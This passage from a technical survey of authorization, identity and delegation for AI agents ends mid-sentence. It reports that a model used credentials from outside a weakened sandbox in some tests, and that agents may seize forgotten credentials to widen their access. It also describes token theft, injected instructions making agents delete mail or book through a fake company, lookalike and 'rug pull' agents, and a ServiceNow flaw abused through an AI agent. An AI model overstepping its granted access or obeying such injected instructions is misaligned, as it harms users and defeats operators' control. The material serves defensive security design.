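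What a theft is worth depends on where it happens:

| What the thief copies | What the thief can do |
|---|---|
| The planning agent's original macaroon, with T₁ | Pay anyone any amount that Ana's card allows |
| The macaroon sent to the booking agent, with T₃ | Pay Example Air up to €240 at a time |
| The macaroon from the final request, with T₄ | The same, but only before 09:30 |
| The payment service's root key | Create a macaroon with no restrictions |

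The planning agent still has the broad macaroon, T₁, after narrowing it for the booking agent, so an intruder on the planning agent's server can steal T₁. Narrowing helps only against thefts later in the delegation chain. Even then, a macaroon is a bearer credential, so the payment service can't tell a thief from the booking agent if the request is one the narrowed macaroon allows.

*Macaroons Escalated Quickly*, an article from the cloud hosting company Fly.io, gives the example of a banking app that adds a $5 limit to its token just before sending a request. Ideally, the token would then authorise only that request. According to Prakash, Google DeepMind researchers have proposed macaroon-based tokens for delegation between agents.

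Prakash's objection that macaroon restrictions are too simple to express things like budgets seems only partly right. HMAC accepts any text, so a restriction can be as complicated as the payment service can interpret. But a budget across several payments requires the payment service to keep a running total, which text inside the token cannot do.

### Biscuits: the same idea with public keys

The more serious weakness of macaroons is that checking one requires the root key. If the payment service and an airline both have to check Ana's macaroon, they must either share the key or have one query the other each time. If they share it, an intruder who steals the key from the airline can create unrestricted macaroons for the payment service.

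Biscuit replaces the HMAC chain with digital signatures. *Vouchsafe* (2026) describes a Biscuit as a sequence of signed blocks that a service can check offline, with rules in a small logic language. The issuer signs the first block with its private key, and the block includes a new public key. The holder receives the matching private key along with the token. To add a restriction, the holder writes another block containing a fresh public key, signs it with the private key it received, and passes on the extended token with only the fresh private key. The recipient can add a block in the same way but can't remove the last one and continue from there, because they never had the private key that signed it.

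| | Signed JWT from an authorization server | Macaroon | Biscuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can narrow it | The authorization server | Any holder | Any holder |
| What a service needs to check it offline | The issuer's public key | The root key | The issuer's public key |
| Can an intruder at that service create new tokens? | No | Yes, if the root key is there | No |

A thief who steals a Biscuit gets about what they would get from a stolen macaroon, which is the authority left after narrowing. Biscuits are larger because each block adds a signature and a public key, whereas a macaroon keeps only its latest tag.

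*AGENTCAP* (2026) describes a related design for agents. The delegating agent signs each new token, and the verifier goes back through the whole chain to check every signature and confirm that each token permits no more than its parent. The verifier repeats these checks every time instead of relying on an earlier result, and it also checks for withdrawn tokens. AGENTCAP also limits the length of the chain and which types of agent may delegate to which others.

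### When nobody knows what the agent will need

The main objection to all of these mechanisms is that they require someone to specify in advance what the agent will need, which nobody can do. Zhou and Zhang (2026) note in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that an agent's plan is often incomplete when it receives its authority, because it may discover a resource or choose another tool only after seeing earlier results. For example, Ana's booking agent might have permission to add an event to her calendar but not to read it. If the 9:40 flight is full, the agent can't check whether she is free for the next one.

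Developers have good reason to request wider scopes than an agent needs, because a missing permission makes the agent fail visibly, while an unnecessary one causes no trouble until a theft. This was true before agents. *Improving Google A2A Protocol* (2025) reports that Dimova and colleagues found unnecessary scopes in 18.5% of OAuth deployments on the web. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* describes the same habit with agents, which at setup receive every tool their role might need.

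MCP lets an agent request more scopes as it works. If a token lacks a scope needed for a call, the MCP server refuses the call and names the missing scope, and the client requests a new token. That request should also include the scopes the client asked for before, so that it doesn't lose permissions it still needs. The Agentic AI Foundation presents this as useful for long tasks whose needs change.

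A token can also accumulate permissions over time. An agent might start at 9 a.m. with permission to read the calendar, add permission to edit it at 10 a.m., and add permission to share it at noon. A thief who copies the token at 5 p.m. gets all three permissions, even if the agent shared the calendar once and never needed to again. *CreepScope* (2026), a study of authority that agents keep after they have used it, notes that an agent can be authorized for each step and still hold more authority than it needs over its lifetime.

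### MiniScope: calculating the scopes from a plan

Another answer is to wait until the agent has a plan and work out the scopes from that. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, built a system that does this in five steps:

1. MiniScope reads each service's public documentation and records which scopes permit which methods. A method is a single operation, such as deleting an event.
2. The agent submits its plan as a list of methods.
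3. A solver finds the cheapest set of scopes that permits everything in the plan. The cost of a scope is the number of methods it permits.
4. If the agent doesn't already have those scopes, MiniScope asks the user, who can allow them always, for this session or once, or refuse.
5. The agent receives a session token. MiniScope checks each call against the granted scopes and attaches the user's real credentials itself, so the agent never sees them.

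The third step needs a solver because many methods, including 24 of the 37 in Google Calendar, are permitted by more than one scope. Let *x* be 1 for each scope the solver selects and 0 for the rest. The solver minimises the sum of cost × *x*, provided that each planned method is permitted by at least one selected scope.

Choosing the narrowest scope for each method separately can give a worse result. Suppose a plan has two methods. One scope permits the first method and two others, and another permits the second method and two others, each with a penalty of 3. A third scope permits both planned methods and two others, with a penalty of 4. The solver picks the third scope because choosing method by method gives a total penalty of 6.

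Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on requests that language models had written for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom. They compared the scopes chosen by MiniScope's solver with those chosen by language models. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the solver 70–83% of the time, and two open models matched it 20–34% of the time. When the models chose wrongly, they often granted too much access. On tasks across several applications, GPT-5's choices permitted 1.12 times as many methods as the solver's, and Qwen3's permitted 2.19 times as many. Today's models would probably do better, but the solver is also faster and cheaper. On those same tasks, it raised the total time from 4.9 to 5.2 seconds, while GPT-5 raised it to 20.5 seconds and added about $0.06 per request.

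They also used the solver to check the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to other services, and found six that asked for too much:

| Connector | Methods permitted | Methods permitted under the solver's scopes |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Gmail | 50 | 32 |
| ChatGPT, Google Calendar | 12 | 5 |
| ChatGPT, Notion | 32 | 13 |
| ChatGPT, Dropbox | 44 | 25 |
| Claude, Google Drive | 45 | 27 |
| Claude, Notion | 32 | 29 |

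ChatGPT's Gmail and Calendar connectors advertised only reading, but their scopes also allowed changing and deleting messages and events. Someone who stole a Gmail token could have deleted Ana's mail, even though ChatGPT had no feature for doing so. This is the clearest evidence that unforeseeable needs aren't the only reason scopes are too broad, because the companies knew exactly which actions their connectors offered and still requested permission for more.

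Confirmation prompts interrupt the user. In a simulated three months of Gmail use, MiniScope asked for confirmation on 18–60% of requests, depending on how cautious the simulated user was. Real people who are prompted that often may start approving requests without reading them.

A thief who copies the agent's session token gets only the scopes the user granted and has to go through MiniScope's checks. MiniScope keeps the real credentials in its own store, which makes that store the better target. MiniScope does not prevent misuse within a granted scope. If Ana has let the agent delete mail for this session, an instruction hidden in a message can make the agent delete the wrong mail without a new permission prompt.

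An agent may also have no single narrowest scope to request. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examines 517 Google APIs whose documentation lists several scopes for each method, any one of which is enough. Two scopes might both permit the method an agent needs, but if one also lets it read contacts and the other lets it change settings, neither is narrower. MiniScope chooses between such scopes by counting methods, which treats deleting a calendar as no worse than reading its time zone. Zhu and colleagues say that developers can replace the count with another measure, but then someone has to decide how much worse deleting is.

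### Choosing scopes from the task

MiniScope handles one agent at a time. CAPMAS, which Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher published in September 2026, is for systems in which agents delegate to each other. According to Zhou and Zhang, it chooses scopes by comparing their meaning with the task, then puts them in macaroons that each agent can narrow further. In Ana's case, a scope for making payments would match "book a trip", but a scope for deleting calendars would not. The macaroon guarantees that the booking agent can't widen the scopes it receives, but the initial choice of scopes is less certain because the matching may depend on a model. If the deletion scope is wrongly included, it stays in the macaroon until an agent removes it.

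*DelegateGuard* (2026) starts from a wider set of limits. Its first grant limits the purpose of the task, the kinds of data, the operations, where data may go and how many times agents may delegate. Each delegation can narrow any of these limits but cannot widen them.

The timing of the choice also matters. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes CapScope, a system for coding agents in which a model predicts the permissions before the agent has read any files or tool output. Neither the agent nor any sub-agents can exceed the predicted permissions. An attacker who has hidden instructions in a file can't influence the prediction, because no model has read the file yet. But the system also has the least information at that point about what the job will involve.

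*Beyond OAuth* (2026) proposes the narrowest limits, in a system called PAuth. An OAuth scope covers a type of operation, such as making payments, while PAuth permits only the specific operations and details that the user's task implies, such as a particular payment to a particular airline. PAuth allowed every legitimate task and blocked every malicious call on AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests agents against hidden instructions, and on a separate deployment of the OpenClaw agent.

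That perfect score depends on the task containing enough detail. Ana asked for a trip but named neither an airline nor a price. PAuth would have to get those details elsewhere, and if they come from the planning agent's search, the agent will already have read web pages that an attacker may have written.

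## Identity: proving which agent is calling

Narrow limits reduce what a thief can do with a stolen token, but the calendar service still accepts that token from anyone who sends it. To reject the thief's requests, the service needs proof that the caller is the planning agent. People mean several different things by "the planning agent", so it isn't obvious what the proof should cover.

### What "this agent" refers to

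Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, distinguish the trained model, the configured agent, the running program and the authority that someone has delegated to it. They warn that confusing these leads to solutions that don't fit the problem. In Ana's case, "the planning agent" could mean any of the following:

- The **registered client** is the entry called `planning-agent` at the authorization server. There is one entry, however many copies of the agent the operator runs.
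- The **running instance** is one process on one machine. The same agent may run as thousands of instances at once.
- The **configured agent** is a model together with its tools and its prompt, meaning the standing instructions that the operator gives it.
- The **person responsible** is whoever answers for what the agent does. That could be Ana, who asked for the trip, or the company that operates the agent.

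Suppose an intruder edits the planning agent's prompt at 09:30 so that the agent sends every booking through a fake travel company. The intruder changes nothing else, including the key, the program and the model.

| Meaning of "this agent" | Is it still the same agent? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Registered client | Yes | It has the same identifier and the same key |
| Running instance | Yes, unless someone restarts it | It is the same process on the same machine |
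| Configured agent | No | Its prompt is different |
| Person responsible | Yes | Ana and the operator still answer for it |

A service that checks only the client, the instance or the person will accept an agent whose configuration has been altered. Checking the configuration would catch the change, but the standard proofs of identity mostly don't cover it. Instructions hidden in a web page are harder to detect, because they can change what the agent does without changing its configuration.

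Which meaning matters depends on why someone wants to identify the agent. An operator who wants to cut off the agent needs to know the client, while an investigator tracing an intrusion needs to know the instance. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that identifying agents was a recurring theme at the 127th meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that publishes the OAuth standards. She asks why anyone wants to identify agents and what this implies for the people they act for. For example, if Ana's agent used the same identifier across sites, those sites could track Ana.

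Many organisations can't yet identify their agents in any of these senses. Otsuka and colleagues cite a survey in which 21.9% of organisations treated agents as separate parties with their own identities, and 45.6% ran them on shared API keys. When agents share a key, a service can't tell which one is calling. According to *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post on agent identity from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), people also commonly share their passwords with agents or run agents under their own user accounts. The service's records then attribute the agent's actions to the person.

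### DPoP: a signature with every call

Demonstrating Proof of Possession, or DPoP, is an OAuth extension that the IETF published as RFC 9449 in 2023. It turns a bearer token into a sender-constrained one. For the planning agent it works like this:

1. The agent generates a key pair and keeps the private key to itself.
2. When it requests an access token, it includes a DPoP proof. This is a small JWT that the agent signs with its private key and that contains the public key in its header.
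3. The authorization server verifies the signature and computes a hash of the public key, known as its thumbprint. It puts the thumbprint in the access token, in a claim called `cnf`, and signs the token as usual.
4. For each call to the calendar service, the agent signs a new proof and sends it with the token.
5. The calendar service verifies the proof, hashes the public key in its header and compares the result with the thumbprint in the token.

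The proof for a call at 09:10 might contain these claims:

```
{
  "jti": "7f1e0b52",
  "htm": "GET",
  "htu": "https://calendar.example.com/events",
  "iat": 1796461800,
  "ath": "Qm7xT0c..."
}
```

The agent's signed proof contains a serial number, the request's type and address, the time of signing and a hash of the access token. The calendar service checks that the type, address and token hash match the actual request and that the time is recent.

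A thief who has copied only the token can generate a key pair and sign a valid proof with it. The call still fails at step 5, because the thief's public key doesn't match the thumbprint in the token. The thief can't replace that thumbprint without invalidating the authorization server's signature.

A thief might also find a used proof, for instance in a log that shouldn't have recorded it. That proof works only for the same type of request at the same address, and only until the service considers it too old. A service can also remember each proof's serial number and refuse repeats. This is especially worthwhile for payments, because the proof doesn't cover the body of the request. Without this check, a thief could attach the proof from Ana's €240 payment to a payment of a different amount.

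Refresh tokens are a less obvious weakness. The authorization server ties a public client's refresh token to its DPoP key. It doesn't do this for a confidential client, such as Ana's planning agent, because that client has to authenticate itself anyway. An intruder who copies both the refresh token and the client secret from the agent's server can therefore generate a new key pair, request an access token tied to it, and pass every check, even with DPoP working as designed. The operator can make this harder by having the agent authenticate with a private key in secure hardware instead of a secret that an intruder can copy.

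NIST says DPoP mitigates "many token theft scenarios", which seems about right. It could have stopped the Drift thief, but only if Drift had kept its private keys somewhere the thief didn't reach.

### Mutual TLS: tying a token to a connection

TLS is the protocol that encrypts web connections. The server usually presents a certificate, a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular party, and proves that it holds the matching private key. The client does not prove its identity at this stage and sends its token once the connection is open. In mutual TLS, the client also presents a certificate.

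*Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (Budzyn, Brodzik and Szczepkowski, 2026) recommends mutual TLS between agents because bearer tokens are easy to steal and replay. Mutual TLS also lets the receiving agent verify the sender before it processes any of the message. This keeps text from unverified senders away from any language model that reads the messages.

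RFC 8705, from 2020, ties access tokens to these certificates. The authorization server puts a hash of the planning agent's certificate in the token, and the calendar service compares it with a hash of the certificate used on the connection. A thief who has the token and the certificate, which isn't secret, still can't open the connection without the private key. The connection protects the whole request, including the body, and the request carries no separate proof that a thief could capture and reuse.

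Mutual TLS is more awkward to run than DPoP. Large services often put a proxy in front of their servers to handle encryption, and the proxy has to pass the client's certificate on in a header. Unless the proxy also deletes any such header that arrives from outside, anyone can put the planning agent's certificate in one and pass as the agent. The agent also needs new tokens whenever it gets a new certificate, because the token contains a hash of the certificate rather than of the key.

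### SPIFFE: an identity without a stored secret

An agent needs a trusted key before it can prove its identity. Operators often put a first secret in a configuration file for this purpose, the sort of secret that the ARTEX attackers' agents searched GitHub for. The Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone (SPIFFE) avoids the need for that secret by identifying a program from how it is running. It gives the program a workload identity, which is a verifiable identity for running software, with a name such as `spiffe://planner.example/planning-agent`.

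The usual implementation, SPIRE, issues the identity in four steps:

1. A helper program on each machine proves to a central server which machine it is on, for example with a document that the cloud provider has signed.
2. The planning agent starts and asks the helper for an identity. It doesn't present a password or key.
3. The helper asks the operating system which process is calling, and looks up facts about it such as its user account and its container image (the package of files it started from).
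4. If those facts match a rule that the operator has registered, the agent receives a certificate and a private key. They often last about an hour, and SPIRE replaces them automatically.

(SPIRE's own name for the helper is an "agent", which has nothing to do with AI.)

The agent can use the certificate for mutual TLS. SPIFFE also offers identities as JWTs for services that can't use certificates, but these JWTs are bearer tokens, so a thief can replay them until they expire.

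Otsuka and colleagues point out that SPIFFE authenticates a container but not its content. Whether it would catch the prompt that the intruder replaced at 09:30 depends on where the operator keeps the prompt. If the prompt is part of the container image and the rule names that exact image, SPIRE won't issue an identity to a changed image. If the agent loads its prompt from a database at startup, the image stays the same and SPIRE issues the certificate as usual.

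### Signed Agent Cards

DPoP, mutual TLS and SPIFFE help a service identify its caller. When the planning agent hands over Ana's booking, it also needs to verify that it is calling the right booking agent. Agent2Agent (A2A) addresses this with Agent Cards, which are public files that give an agent's name, provider, skills and web address, and describe how callers should authenticate.

The provider can convert the card's contents to a standard form and sign the result, so that differences in spacing or order don't affect verification. The planning agent does the same conversion and verifies the signature with the provider's public key. If an attacker has changed the card's web address to their own, the verification fails.

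Otsuka and colleagues describe the signature on an A2A agent card as protecting only the card's integrity, since A2A leaves identity and authorization to other protocols. Anyone can download a signed card and send it, so the card doesn't authenticate the sender. The planning agent also needs an independent reason to trust the signing key. Budzyn and colleagues describe attackers who give a malicious agent almost the same name as a genuine one, which can lead a model to treat the two as equivalent or even choose the fake. The attacker can sign the fake agent's card with their own key, and the signature will be valid.

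They also describe "rug pull" attacks, in which an agent behaves well until it wins approval, then changes. The signature on its card remains valid if the description hasn't changed. A customer who runs the agent's software can prevent unannounced updates by accepting only a specific version, but the booking agent runs on another company's servers.

### Copied keys and controlled hosts

A thief who copies a private key can use it anywhere. An operator can prevent copying by keeping the key in a security chip that signs data but never releases the key. An intruder who controls the machine can't copy the key, but can use the chip to sign data, as the agent does.

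| Mechanism | What it proves | What a thief with a copy of the key can do | What an intruder who controls the host can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPoP | The caller holds the key that matches the token | Use any stolen token tied to that key, from anywhere | Sign a proof for any call the token permits |
| Mutual TLS | The client on this connection holds the certificate's key | Connect as the agent until the certificate expires or services reject it | Connect as the agent |
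| SPIFFE certificate | SPIRE recognised the process and gave it this name | Pass as the agent until the certificate expires, often within an hour | Obtain new certificates, possibly for every program on that machine |
| Signed Agent Card | The holder of the signing key approved this description and address | Publish a card that directs tasks to the thief's address | Read every task that arrives at the genuine address |

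A token's scope and audience still limit both the thief and the intruder.

Removing an intruder from the machine doesn't always end the attack, even when the key is stored in a chip. With DPoP, the intruder can sign proofs with future dates while still on the machine, then use them later with the stolen token. As an optional defence, RFC 9449 lets the service send the client a fresh random value and require it in the next proof, so proofs signed earlier fail.

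### ServiceNow: checking the program but not the user

A service may also have to determine which user a program is acting for. In January 2026 the security company AppOmni disclosed CVE-2025-12420, a flaw in ServiceNow's handling of this step. Large companies use ServiceNow for IT support and other internal requests, and its Virtual Agent chatbot can take messages from outside programs, such as a workplace chat app. For each message, ServiceNow has to determine which program sent it and which employee wrote it.

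Both checks were weak. ServiceNow identified the program by a fixed secret that was the same for every customer, so anyone who learned it could use it against all of them. ServiceNow identified the employee by email address alone, and automatically linked the message to the account with that address. An outsider who knew the secret and an administrator's email address could therefore act as that administrator without logging in, bypassing the password and second factor.

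AppOmni used one of ServiceNow's own AI agents to show how much damage this could do. An attacker acting as an administrator could have the agent create a new account and give it administrator rights. The attacker could then keep using that account without relying on the flaw. ServiceNow had fixed its hosted systems in October 2025, before the disclosure, and said it knew of no attacks.

A separate secret for each customer would have blocked most outsiders, and mutual TLS or DPoP would have been stronger. But these measures would have verified only the program, so any program with a genuine key could still have sent a message in any employee's name. To link the accounts safely, ServiceNow could require each employee to log in once from the outside program, or require a signed statement from the company's identity provider. Ana's calendar service would need one of the same safeguards if the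 booking agent proved its own identity but identified her only by her email address.

### Credential brokers

An agent can't leak a secret that it has never seen. A credential broker is a separate program that holds the secrets and gives the agent only a handle, a label that has no value anywhere else. MiniScope does something similar when it attaches the user's real credentials to a call. If the booking agent used a broker, Ana's payment would work like this:

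1. The broker stores the payment token along with a rule that the token may go only to `payments.example.com`.
2. The booking agent receives the handle `ana-payments`.
3. To pay, the agent sends its request to the broker with the handle where the token would normally be.
4. The broker verifies which program is calling, for instance by its SPIFFE certificate, and checks the destination against the rule.
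5. It replaces the handle with the token, forwards the request and returns the answer.

Without the rule about destinations, an attacker who misled the agent could have it send a request to the attacker's own website, and the broker would attach the token. The broker should also remove the token from any reply, because some services repeat parts of a request in their error messages.

Agents sometimes take credentials that nobody gave them, a risk that brokers also address. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox in 3.1% of test scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5 (*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, November 2026). NIST warns that even an agent with strict limits may find a forgotten credential and use it to gain more access, and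 that API keys and tokens often lie unprotected in configuration files and logs. A broker helps only if the operator also removes those exposed credentials.

A handle that turns up in a prompt or a log is useless to an outsider. An intruder on the agent's machine can still send requests through the broker, but only to permitted destinations and only while their access lasts. As with MiniScope, the store of credentials becomes the most valuable target. For this reason Project Navi, a small company, proposed a design for coding agents in a comment to NIST that treats the agent as untrusted and puts the agent, the broker and the program that carries out privileged actions in three separate containers. A misled agent can still request a payment that the rules allow.

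### Binding identity to a model, a program or a ledger

Some researchers want the identity itself to cover what the agent is running. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, combine four kinds of evidence:

- static facts about the agent, including a hash of its model's weights (the numbers that the model learned in training) and a snapshot of its configuration
- measurements of its behaviour, such as its response time and how often it refuses requests
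- a cryptographic key
- a signed link to its owner

A hash of a model's weights isn't enough to identify an agent. Ramil and colleagues acknowledge that two agents built on the same model release have the same hash, so the hash identifies a group of agents. The hash also stays the same when someone replaces an agent's prompt. Many agents use a model through another company's API, so their operators don't have the weights to hash.

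It is also hard to prove that the hash describes the model actually running. An agent could report the hash of an approved model and run a different one. Special hardware can sign a record of the software it has loaded, but Ramil and colleagues exclude such hardware so that their design works on ordinary machines. Instead, they look for inconsistencies in behaviour. In their example, an agent's documentation specifies replies within 200 milliseconds, but its measured response time is 220. They say a change to the model, a busy server or malicious modification could explain the difference, so one measurement can't identify the cause. More measurements would help, but an agent that books through a fake travel company might be just as fast and refuse no more requests than before.

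Their protection against impersonation depends on the private key, not the model hash, so a thief who steals the key can impersonate the agent, just as with DPoP.

*Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the weakness that a thief with an agent's key can run any program and sign its output as the agent. Its system, BAID, derives the agent's identifier from the agent's name, its user's identifier, and hashes of its program and configuration. The agent then runs inside a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which proves that this exact program produced the output without revealing the private data it used. If the prompt is part of the configuration, replacing the prompt changes the hash and the agent can no longer produce a valid proof. BAID is therefore the only design here meant to detect the intruder's edit directly.

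The proofs take a long time to produce. On a laptop-class computer with an Apple M1 chip, Lin and colleagues needed 15 seconds to prove that the right user was present, 31 seconds for the configuration and about 38 to 40 seconds for each turn of a conversation. That adds up to about two minutes and 42 seconds for a three-turn conversation. Checking the last proof took 93 milliseconds. The wait to produce the proofs might be acceptable before a large purchase, but not every time an agent reads a calendar.

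BAID's proofs also leave out a good deal:

- The language model runs elsewhere. BAID proves that a reply came from a particular company's server, but that company may have changed the model.
- Hidden instructions in a web page reach the program as ordinary input. The program processes them correctly, and the proof is valid.
- The check on the user compares a new face scan with a stored one, and the proof covers only the comparison. An intruder who copied the stored scan could submit it as the new one and get a perfect match, unless trusted hardware vouches for the camera.

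Otsuka and colleagues object more broadly that even a correct proof of what an agent is can't guarantee what it will do, because a language model can give different outputs for the same input.

BAID records its identifiers on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company controls. Other proposals also use ledgers, usually with decentralised identifiers (DIDs). A DID points to a document containing the agent's public keys, and the agent proves it owns the DID by signing with the matching private key. Ramil and colleagues argue that agents need DIDs because no central registrar could keep up with agents that appear and disappear so quickly on platforms that don't trust each other.

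The design by Budzyn and colleagues puts these documents and a list of withdrawn credentials on a ledger that only approved members can write to. The credentials themselves stay with the agents. A credential might be a signed statement that the booking agent may make a payment for one task. If monitoring software detects that someone has taken over an agent, it triggers a program on the ledger that replaces the agent's keys or disables its identifier.

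A ledger makes it hard to alter an identifier's history secretly, but it doesn't show that the agent behind the identifier is honest. Ramil and colleagues assume that attackers can register valid DIDs at negligible cost. A stolen key also looks normal on the ledger until someone reports it. Even then, as Budzyn and colleagues note, the thief's connections fail immediately only if the other party checks the ledger during each handshake. Otherwise the thief can keep opening connections until the agent's current certificate expires. Two companies that already trust each other's web domains can get much the same protection with ordinary certificates, so the case for a ledger is strongest between parties that don't have that trust.

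### What NIST is asking

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) is working on practical guidance. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) set out the project in February in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* and invited comments until April 2. They ask what information an agent's identity must include, whether it should be fixed or change with each task, and whether to tie it to particular hardware, software or organisations. They also ask what counts as strong authentication for an agent, how to issue, update and withdraw its keys, and how to link it to a person who approves its actions.

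They plan to build on existing standards where possible, including OAuth, MCP and SPIFFE. Another candidate is SCIM, a standard for creating, updating and removing accounts across many systems. SCIM doesn't authenticate anyone, but it could help a company find and remove the accounts of agents it no longer uses.

According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, industry coalitions on cybersecurity and digital identity argue that websites need a reliable way to distinguish people, authorised agents, and malicious bots. Existing bot-detection tools try to block all automation, so they are poorly suited to recognising authorised agents. The coalitions want a cryptographic link between an agent and the person who authorised it.

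NIST has since released a summary of the comments and opened an online hub where it will publish project material and take feedback on a rolling basis, according to NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. (The project's page now uses "SI", for "super intelligence", where the concept paper had "AI".) In September, NIST (2026) also finalised its separate guidelines on protecting tokens, which Galluzzo and Regenscheid had published as a draft. Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) was published in October as the second post in the series that began in August.

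The August post partly answers the question of what an agent's identity should cover. NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, linked to the identity of the user or system that operates it. This covers the registered client and the person responsible but not the model or the prompt, so an agent would keep its credentials if its prompt were replaced.

NIST also expects consumer agents to be harder to identify than a company's own, because a business has little control over the agents its customers use and may not be able to tell those agents from people. The FIDO Alliance, which develops standards for logging in without passwords, is in the early stages of looking at credentials that would link agents to their users. Booth and colleagues limit the NCCoE's first project to agents inside organisations and exclude outside agents from untrusted sources. The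 case of a calendar service receiving a call from an unfamiliar company's booking agent would have to wait for a later phase.

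## Delegation: acting for someone else through a chain of agents

The booking agent can prove its identity to the payment service, but that doesn't show that Ana gave it any authority. Her authority passed to the planning agent and then to the booking agent, and neither step was visible to the payment service. A delegation chain is the sequence of parties through which authority passes from the first principal to the current actor, in this case Ana, the planning agent, and the booking agent. The standard way to record a chain in a token is token exchange, an OAuth extension that the IETF published in 2020 as RFC 8693.

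### Delegation and impersonation

In delegation, the booking agent acts for Ana but remains identifiable as a separate party, whereas in impersonation the payment service can't tell the agent's acts from Ana's own. Under the RFC's definition, an impersonator has all of the user's rights, but only within a defined context, which can be very small. For example, an impersonation token might allow a single payment of €240, and the payment service would still record that Ana paid.

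Impersonation is therefore a different problem from excessive access. A thief could do more harm with a broad delegation token than with that €240 impersonation token. Delegation changes the information the payment service has when accepting or rejecting the call, and what it can record afterwards.

Many ordinary OAuth tokens fall in between. The planning agent's nine o'clock token contains Ana's identifier as the subject and the agent's identifier in `client_id`, so the calendar service can infer that the agent made the call. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) calls this implicit delegation. The inference fails when one client registration covers several agents or when a request passes through other services first.

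### Exchanging Ana's token

At 09:05 the planning agent hands over the booking, along with a token that the authorization server has issued for this purpose. Its main claims are:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com/",
  "sub": "ana-5521",
  "aud": "https://booking.example.net/",
  "scope": "events.write payments.create",
  "exp": 1796462700,
  "act": { "sub": "planning-agent" },
  "may_act": { "sub": "booking-agent" }
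}
```

The `act` claim identifies the current actor, the planning agent. The `may_act` claim identifies a party that may act for Ana next. The payment service would refuse this token because the token's audience is the booking agent.

In the exchange, this token serves as the subject token, which represents the person for whom the booking agent is requesting a new token. The booking agent adds an actor token, which represents the party that will do the acting. Here that is a short JWT with `booking-agent` as its subject. At 09:10 the agent sends both to the authorization server (shown without the usual web encoding):

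```
POST /token HTTP/1.1
Host: login.example.com
Authorization: Basic BOOKING-AGENT-ID-AND-SECRET

grant_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:grant-type:token-exchange
&resource=https://payments.example.com/
&scope=payments.create
&subject_token=TOKEN-FROM-PLANNING-AGENT
&subject_token_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:access_token
&actor_token=BOOKING-AGENT-JWT
&actor_token_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:jwt
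```

The authorization server authenticates the booking agent by its secret, validates both tokens and compares the booking agent with the `may_act` claim. If its policy allows the request, it issues a new token:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com/",
  "sub": "ana-5521",
  "aud": "https://payments.example.com/",
  "scope": "payments.create",
  "iat": 1796461800,
  "exp": 1796462100,
  "act": {
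    "sub": "booking-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "planning-agent" }
  }
}
```

The subject is still Ana. The outer `act` identifies the booking agent as the current actor, and the inner one identifies the planning agent as an earlier actor. With more agents, the earliest would be the most deeply nested. An `act` object contains only facts that identify the actor, so an expiry time inside one would have no meaning. The booking agent then gets its calendar token by making a second request with the calendar service's address and the `events.write` scope.

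If the booking agent sends no actor token, the RFC treats the request as one for impersonation, and the new token in its example has a subject but no `act` claim. Even when the authorization server receives both tokens, it can leave out the actor, so the payment service can't assume that a token without `act` came from Ana herself unless it knows the server's policy.

### What a thief can get by exchanging a token

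An intruder who copies the handover token can't use it at the payment service, but might be able to exchange it for a token that works there. The RFC lets each authorization server decide whether to require client authentication. Jones and colleagues warn that without it, anyone with a compromised token can exchange it for others. The intruder could get one token for payments and another for the calendar, so the stolen token's narrow audience would protect neither service.

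| What the thief has | No client authentication | Client authentication | Client authentication and a `may_act` check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The handover token | New tokens | Refusal | Refusal |
| The handover token and another registered client's secret | New tokens | New tokens, unless the server's policy forbids it | Refusal |
| The handover token and the booking agent's secret | New tokens | New tokens | New tokens |

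Client authentication gives little protection if anyone can register as a client. South describes how MCP relied on Dynamic Client Registration, which lets a program register itself with an authorization server and receive credentials immediately. Open registration does not link a client to a real developer or company. A thief could register a new client, authenticate as that client and exchange the stolen token. The `may_act` claim would be the more useful defence here, but the RFC permits the server to use it without requiring it to.

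The authorization server also has to know the next actor when it issues the token. If the planning agent compares three booking agents before picking one, it has to go back to the server for a token that identifies the agent it chose. It could instead request a token without a `may_act` claim, which would be quicker but would lose the protection the claim provides.

Exchanging a token normally leaves the original valid, so the booking agent's own exchange would still succeed after the thief's. Nobody would notice anything wrong unless the handover token was single-use.

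A thief may also keep access for longer, because the new token can outlast the original. In the RFC's delegation example, the new token expires 59 minutes after the original. Cancelling the original doesn't necessarily cancel the new token.

### Earlier actors and false histories

Under the RFC, the payment service must base its decision only on the token's top-level claims and the current actor. Earlier actors are listed for information and must not affect access. This protects the service if someone inserts a respected agent's name earlier in the chain to make a payment look safer.

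Suppose the payment service is alerted at 09:12 that an intruder controls the planning agent. The booking agent's token lists `planning-agent`, but a strict reading of the rule doesn't let the payment service refuse the payment for that reason. It has to rely on the authorization server to stop issuing tokens for chains that include the planning agent. An early IETF draft on actor chains calls the result a "Delegation Auditability Gap", since resource servers can't verify the full path.

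One reason not to trust the inner names too much is that, as McGuinness points out, a server that reissues a token doesn't independently authenticate the earlier actors in it. It may only be copying what another server wrote.

A dishonest booking agent can't edit a token that the authorization server has signed, but it has other ways to mislead the payment service or Ana:

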